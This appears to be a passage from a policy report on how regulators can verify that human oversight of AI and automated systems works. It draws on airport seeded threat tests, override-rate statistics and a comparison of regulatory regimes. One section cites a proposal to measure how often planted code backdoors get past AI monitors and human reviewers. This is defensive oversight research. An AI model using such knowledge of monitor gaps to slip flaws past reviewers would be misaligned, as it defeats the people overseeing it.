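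The substance of the Manchester Compact can't yet be compared with these texts. Its stated subjects also include disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use. If governments agree only that people should stay in control, companies will have nothing new to demonstrate. The commitment to independent checks could matter more, especially if it led countries to accept common tests of whether an overseer can catch an error. According to Business Quarter's December report, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so a binding version probably won't come soon.

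### Paying when the fallback fails

Bauer instead proposes that a provider certify its human fallback by pledging to pay the client a large sum if the work fails. Bauer reasons that a company whose experts really catch the AI's mistakes will seldom have to pay, so it can afford a pledge that would ruin a company with nominal reviewers. Bauer discloses having founded and now running a compliance advisory firm, which might benefit from interest in such schemes.

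The pledge has to exceed the value of the engagement because clients can't prove every failure. If an engagement is worth *v* and the client can prove a failure with probability *θ*, the pledge has to be at least *v* ÷ *θ* to compensate the client on average. For a €100,000 engagement in which the client could prove half of all failures, the minimum pledge is €200,000.

A pledge of that size works only if the provider has the money or insurance to pay it and courts are willing to enforce a payment of twice the loss. Insurers began excluding some losses from generative AI in January 2026. American courts generally refuse to enforce such penalties. English courts have been more willing to enforce them since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, as long as the sum is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that keeping a human fallback could be such an interest, but knows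 of no court that has accepted this.

The central result of Bauer's model is that this market can get stuck, because courts will protect the interest only if large pledges distinguish good fallbacks from bad ones, and pledges can do that only if courts enforce them. A computer has checked the logical core of the argument. The legal figures are calibrated rather than estimated from data, so the model is better evidence that a market could get stuck this way than that any particular country's market has.

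The proposal is attractive for Article 14 because it rewards results, so a regulator would not have to decide whether a training course was good enough. It would work best for a business client who commissions an expert report and can tell when the report is wrong. A pledge to the benefits agency would not protect a family that receives too little aid, because the family is not the provider's client and may never learn of the mistake.

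A pledge also does not separate the human reviewers' contribution from the AI's. Suppose the AI fails in one engagement in 100 and the pledge is €200,000. If clients can prove half of the failures, the company expects to pay €1,000 per engagement without reviewers, or €200 with reviewers who catch 80% of the failures. The €800 saved might cover the cost of a careful review. If the AI improves until it fails once in 10,000 engagements, the same reviewers save the company only €8 per engagement. The company could then dismiss them and keep the pledge, leaving clients with a reliable service but no human fallback.

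## How the methods of verification compare across the cases

Under a payment pledge, clients have to find out whether the human fallback works. In the other cases, a regulator or court has to judge, and the evidence available to it varies widely. In the table, a dash means no known sanction over the human fallback.

| Case | The human's role | Evidence before approval | Evidence during operation | Who holds the detailed data | Sanctions used |
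|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cars, California | Continuous monitor | Driver records, training outline, safety case description | Takeovers after system failures, crashes | The company | Permit revoked over drivers' records |
| Driverless cars, California | Person on call | Assistants' training, staffing plan, response times | Immobilizations, crashes | The company | Cruise's permits, after a crash |
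| Lane keeping cars, UN Regulation 157 | Driver who takes over on request | Tests of the driver monitoring and the handover | Critical incidents | The recorder in each car | – |
| Drone waivers, US | Remote pilot | Written description of crew and procedures | Serious accidents, some flight reports, inspections | The operator | Waiver and pilot's license suspended after an accident |
| Exempt clinical software, US | Reviewer before the decision | None | None routinely | Hospitals and developers, if anyone | – |
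| AI prescribing, Utah | Reviewer before the decision, later after it | The company's plan | Agreement rates, complaints, sample cases | The company | – |
| Insurance denials, California | Reviewer before the decision | Written policies | Sampled case files every three years | The insurer | – |
| Automated decisions, GDPR | Reviewer before the decision | The company's own risk assessment, on request | None routinely | The company | Court ruling against Uber |
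| High-risk systems, EU AI Act | Set by the provider and deployer | Mostly self-assessment | Serious incidents, logs on request | The provider and deployer | Main duties not yet in force |

In nearly every case, the company keeps the most informative records. Uber had video of its safety drivers, Cigna had monthly scorecards for its doctors, and Waymo has its assistants' answers, but no regulator has routinely received any of these.

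Regulation 157 has the most demanding test before approval, because an official watches the car signal for the driver to take over and then stop when nobody responds. This tests the car's part of the handover. None of the nine regimes requires a regulator to measure, before approval or afterwards, how often the people in the fallback role catch a failure.

### What each method can prove

The methods differ mainly in how close they come to the moment when a person has to notice a problem and act. They are ranked here from the strongest evidence that a fallback works to the weakest.

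| Rank | Method | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeded tests | The person catches most errors of the kinds planted | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| 2 | Direct observation | The person is watching and has time and working controls | Whether they would recognize an error |
| 3 | Logs | When the person acted and how long they took | What they looked at or understood |
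| 4 | Incident reports | How the fallback performed in one real failure | Failures that nobody noticed |
| 5 | Rosters and training records | The company assigned and trained someone | How that person works |
| 6 | Certification | The person once met a standard, or the company says so | Anything since then |

The methods would rank differently for proving that a fallback is nominal. A roster is weak evidence that reviewers are careful, but it can show that they don't have time to be. If two people work eight hours each and approve 4,000 cases between them, they have about 14 seconds per case, even without breaks. Cigna's reported review times are strong evidence of the same problem. It makes sense for a regulator to start with the cheap records and pay for a test only if the records don't already show that the fallback is nominal.

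Written descriptions can also expose a flawed oversight arrangement. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how, and tried it on four cases. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of the two official overseers would take responsibility, the kind of problem an auditor can find in an afternoon.

Incident reports could arguably rank above logs, since investigators learned far more about the Tempe crash than any log contains. However, logs cover the ordinary days of operation that an investigation of a single crash does not.

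The value of a certificate depends on what someone had to do to get it. The UK version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires people who operate airport X-ray machines to pass a standardized, seeded image test before they are certified. They must pass it again at least every three years, and recertification also includes an evaluation of their performance at work. California's certificate for safety drivers requires a course with no final test.

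The ranking also depends on the role. A safety driver's main job is to watch the road, so random video clips measure the job almost directly. Video of a reviewer who reads case files would show only a person facing a screen.

### Why override rates mislead

Regulators who want a number for human review often reach for the override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. Suppose a system gets 2% of its cases wrong. A careful reviewer catches 90% of those errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs. The override rate is

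0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.78%.

A second reviewer pays no attention and rejects 2.78% of outputs at random.

| Per 10,000 cases | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| System errors | 200 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 194 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 98 | 272 |
| All overrides | 278 | 278 |

The two have the same override rate, but one misses nearly ten times as many errors as the other. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues more generally that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading such figures alongside the reasons for rejection, the time spent and a review of actual cases.

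An override rate of zero is more informative. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That seems right if the run is long enough, since someone who approves 1,000 outputs in a row from the system in the example has let through about 20 errors. The paper also suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, but this would not distinguish the two reviewers in the table. Both have an override rate of 2.78%, which looks reasonable beside an error rate of 2%.

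Checking whether overrides were correct would distinguish the careful reviewer from the random one. About 65% of the careful reviewer's overrides correct a real error, compared with 2% of the random reviewer's, so an expert who re-examined 30 from each would see the difference. But a reviewer who overrides only the most obvious errors would get a perfect score, so the expert would have to examine accepted outputs too. The careful reviewer misses so few errors that the expert would need to examine about 1,450 cases to have a 95% chance of finding one.

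*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a better log design, in which reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. A regulator could then count how often reviewers disagreed with the machine at first and how often they changed their judgment to match it. But reviewers have to do the whole task themselves, which removes much of the time saved by automating it.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

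In a seeded test, the tester doesn't have to search for rare errors because the tester already knows where they are. Bombs and guns rarely turn up in real luggage, so many airports have for years tested screeners with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image.

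The best published evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed about 1.2 million threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat image into the X-rays of 2.9% of bags.

The researchers compared these results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who caught more of the inserted images also caught more of the real items. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. This shows regulators considering the method that performance on planted errors can predict performance on real objects.

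Screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the inserted images, so the two scores are not interchangeable. A regulator should therefore treat a seeded score as an optimistic estimate of the share of real failures a person would catch, and as a better guide to who is improving or falling behind than to that exact share.

Planted errors may also improve reviewers' performance, because people stay vigilant more easily when targets are less rare and feedback is frequent. If a company runs a seeded test for a month and then stops, that performance might decline again.

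The same data can show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for aviation security, describes a study of inserted images in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. A robotaxi company could use planted questions to find out how long its remote assistants stay accurate, instead of adopting a time limit from truck driving.

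### How many planted errors are enough

If a reviewer catches all 30 planted errors, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence that the reviewer's true detection rate is above about 90%, because someone with a 90% rate would have only a 4% chance of catching them all (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a reviewer who handles 100 cases a day would see 30 planted errors in about 1,000 cases, or two weeks of work.

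Requiring a perfect score would be harsh, though, because a reviewer who catches 95% of errors would get 30 out of 30 only about one time in five. If the regulator allowed one miss, it would need 46 planted errors to support the same conclusion.

Comparing individual screeners takes many more images. Buser and colleagues found that roughly 100 images per screener gave scores of minimum reliability, meaning that about 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was noise. This was enough only when the average score was below 90%. In the last half-year, when most screeners scored very well and were hard to tell apart, reaching the same reliability took 189 images. The researchers recommend higher reliability when a score affects someone's job, and this required an average of 214 images or more.

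Pooling everyone's results is quicker but can hide reviewers who miss most errors. If 18 reviewers catch 95% of errors and two catch 20%, the group averages 87.5%, even though the cases that go to those two have little human fallback.

The method could extend to AI agents that write software. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. Companies would also report the time from an agent's action to the fix, divided into how long a monitor takes to flag the action, how long a person then takes to review the flag, and how long that person takes to resolve it. These times are reported separately because a slow monitor and a slow reviewer need different remedies.

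Any report of the combined share of missed flaws should include a separate figure for the human reviewers, because the combined share can be low even when reviewers catch few of the flaws that reach them. If the monitors catch 95% of the flaws and reviewers catch a fifth of the rest, 4% get through, compared with 5% without reviewers.

### Cheating, cost and safety

The simplest way to cheat on a seeded test is to recognize it, since screeners who learn to spot fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 inserted images. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Familiarity with the images has a similar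 effect on scores. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether scores at their airport rose over four years because screeners improved or because they had seen the images before.

Covert tests are also less reliable when the people being tested know what to expect or recognize the testers. Defense Daily reports that officials at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at most American airports, compromised covert tests in 2006 by circulating the testers' methods and a description of one of them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that local TSA staff who ran covert tests at their own airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognize. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after TSA discussed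 the findings with its local managers.

Results can also go missing. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports sent TSA no inserted-image results in fiscal year 2013, partly because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software and older ones could not upload data automatically. GAO later marked its recommendation on complete data as implemented. A company might use such technical problems as an excuse to avoid reporting a poor score, so a regulator should count missing results as a failure until the company explains them.

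The least obvious loophole is to reject too much. The European airport's system did not measure false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have scored 100%. At airports, each flag leads to a search and a longer queue, which discourages excessive flagging, but a doctor who rejects every AI prescription might face no such pressure.

Writing good errors takes most of the effort. Adding 300 planted cases to 10,000 real ones, at two minutes each, takes ten hours of reviewers' time. But the European rules require an airport that uses inserted images as on-the-job training to have a library of at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles, and the airport in the study replaced at least a tenth of its images every year. Langer and colleagues note that empirical tests of oversight also need people trained in psychology or user research, whom a small company may not have. A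 regulator or trade association could maintain a shared library of errors, as long as it kept the current ones secret.

The safety of a planted-error test depends on whether someone can withdraw the error before it does damage. That is easy with a fictional insurance claim and fairly easy with a remote assistant, who could receive a recorded street scene between two live requests. The company should suspend the test when real cars are waiting, as they were in the San Francisco blackout. Planting a steering fault in a test car on a public road would be reckless, so safety drivers need to be tested on a closed track or in a simulator, where they will probably be more alert than usual.

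Reviewers may also come to think of every error as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who has just learned that an alarm was not caused by a planted image may wrongly assume the bag is safe. They recommend keeping covert tests with real items, both for this reason and because planted images test only the reading of the X-ray and not the search that follows.

### What regulators have punished

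Regulators rarely measure whether people intervene and, as expected, rarely punish a failure to do so. In none of the following cases did the authority act because it had measured how often a company's people missed failures. California acted against Cruise after a crash and a disputed account of it, and against Pony.ai over drivers' records. The FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver after a drone hit a child. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

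The Amsterdam ruling against Uber comes closest to an exception, since the judges looked at the quality of human review without waiting for an accident. But Uber lost because it had not shown that its review was meaningful, and nobody had measured how many wrongful deactivations its staff caught.

These cases are prominent, so they would not include one in which a regulator quietly told a company to add a second driver. The pattern still suggests that a company with inattentive reviewers faces little risk of regulatory action if its records are tidy and it has had no accidents.

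Regulators can attach consequences to measured performance, as they do in airport screening. American screeners who fail a covert test must stop doing the tested task until they complete remedial training. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that at many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum on inserted images must retrain and pass an image test before they resume work.

Organizations seem to face less pressure than individuals do. In 2017, undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives through TSA checkpoints around 80% of the time, according to an unnamed ABC News source cited by Fortune (2017). Equipment and procedures were partly to blame, so the figure does not measure the screeners' attention alone. Congress called the results disturbing, and TSA promised improvements.

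The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, finished another undercover audit in November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that by March 2026 the department had not sent the formal response due within 90 days and had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. As a result, TSA, which needed to fix the problem, could not properly discuss it with the auditors.

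A permit could avoid this kind of delay by stating the consequence in advance. For example, if a company's reviewers caught fewer than 80% of planted errors in a quarter, every decision would need a second reviewer until the original reviewers passed a new test. Utah already has a similar rule for injuries. In a pilot like Nolla's, a severe injury returns every case to a physician. A bad test score could trigger the same rule before anyone gets hurt.

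### When the person makes the result worse

A fallback that passes all these tests may still not be worth having. If the system is more accurate than the person, some of the person's corrections will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The careful reviewer from the override example reduces the number of wrong results from 200 to 118 per 10,000 cases. These consist of 20 errors the reviewer missed and 98 correct outputs the reviewer made wrong. If the system improved until it erred in only 0.5% of cases and the reviewer stayed the same, the reviewer would increase the number of wrong results from 50 to about 105.

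If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides, the reviewer reduces the number of wrong results only if

*e* > *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*).

For this reviewer the threshold is about 1.1%. A regulator needs both *c* and *w* to tell whether a company is above or below it, and a seeded test that includes correct cases measures both.

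*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks where people chose between options, which is what most reviewers do.

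The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. If the paper's reasoning is right, losses are now more likely in any task where the system has come to outperform the person.

The experiments mostly measured average accuracy, but many fallback conditions exist to prevent rare disasters. This is one reason not to conclude that regulators should drop human fallbacks. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct output, the reviewer in the example does more good than harm as long as the system's error rate is above about 0.1%. Similarly, it is acceptable for a safety driver to brake unnecessarily now and then if the driver would actually prevent a death.

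A person overseeing an AI system can do more than overrule single decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and can retrain, restrict or suspend the system. Someone who is worse than the AI at diagnosing one patient may still be very good at noticing that a software update has doubled complaints. For a highly accurate system, a regulator might do better to require a well-informed person with the power to switch it off than a reviewer for every case.

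The skill of the human fallback may not last. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI was responsible, the doctors were getting worse at the task they would have to do alone if it failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without the machine and regular seeded tests of how well people do unaided. A hospital could compare those scores from year to year to see whether its doctors' unaided skill is declining.
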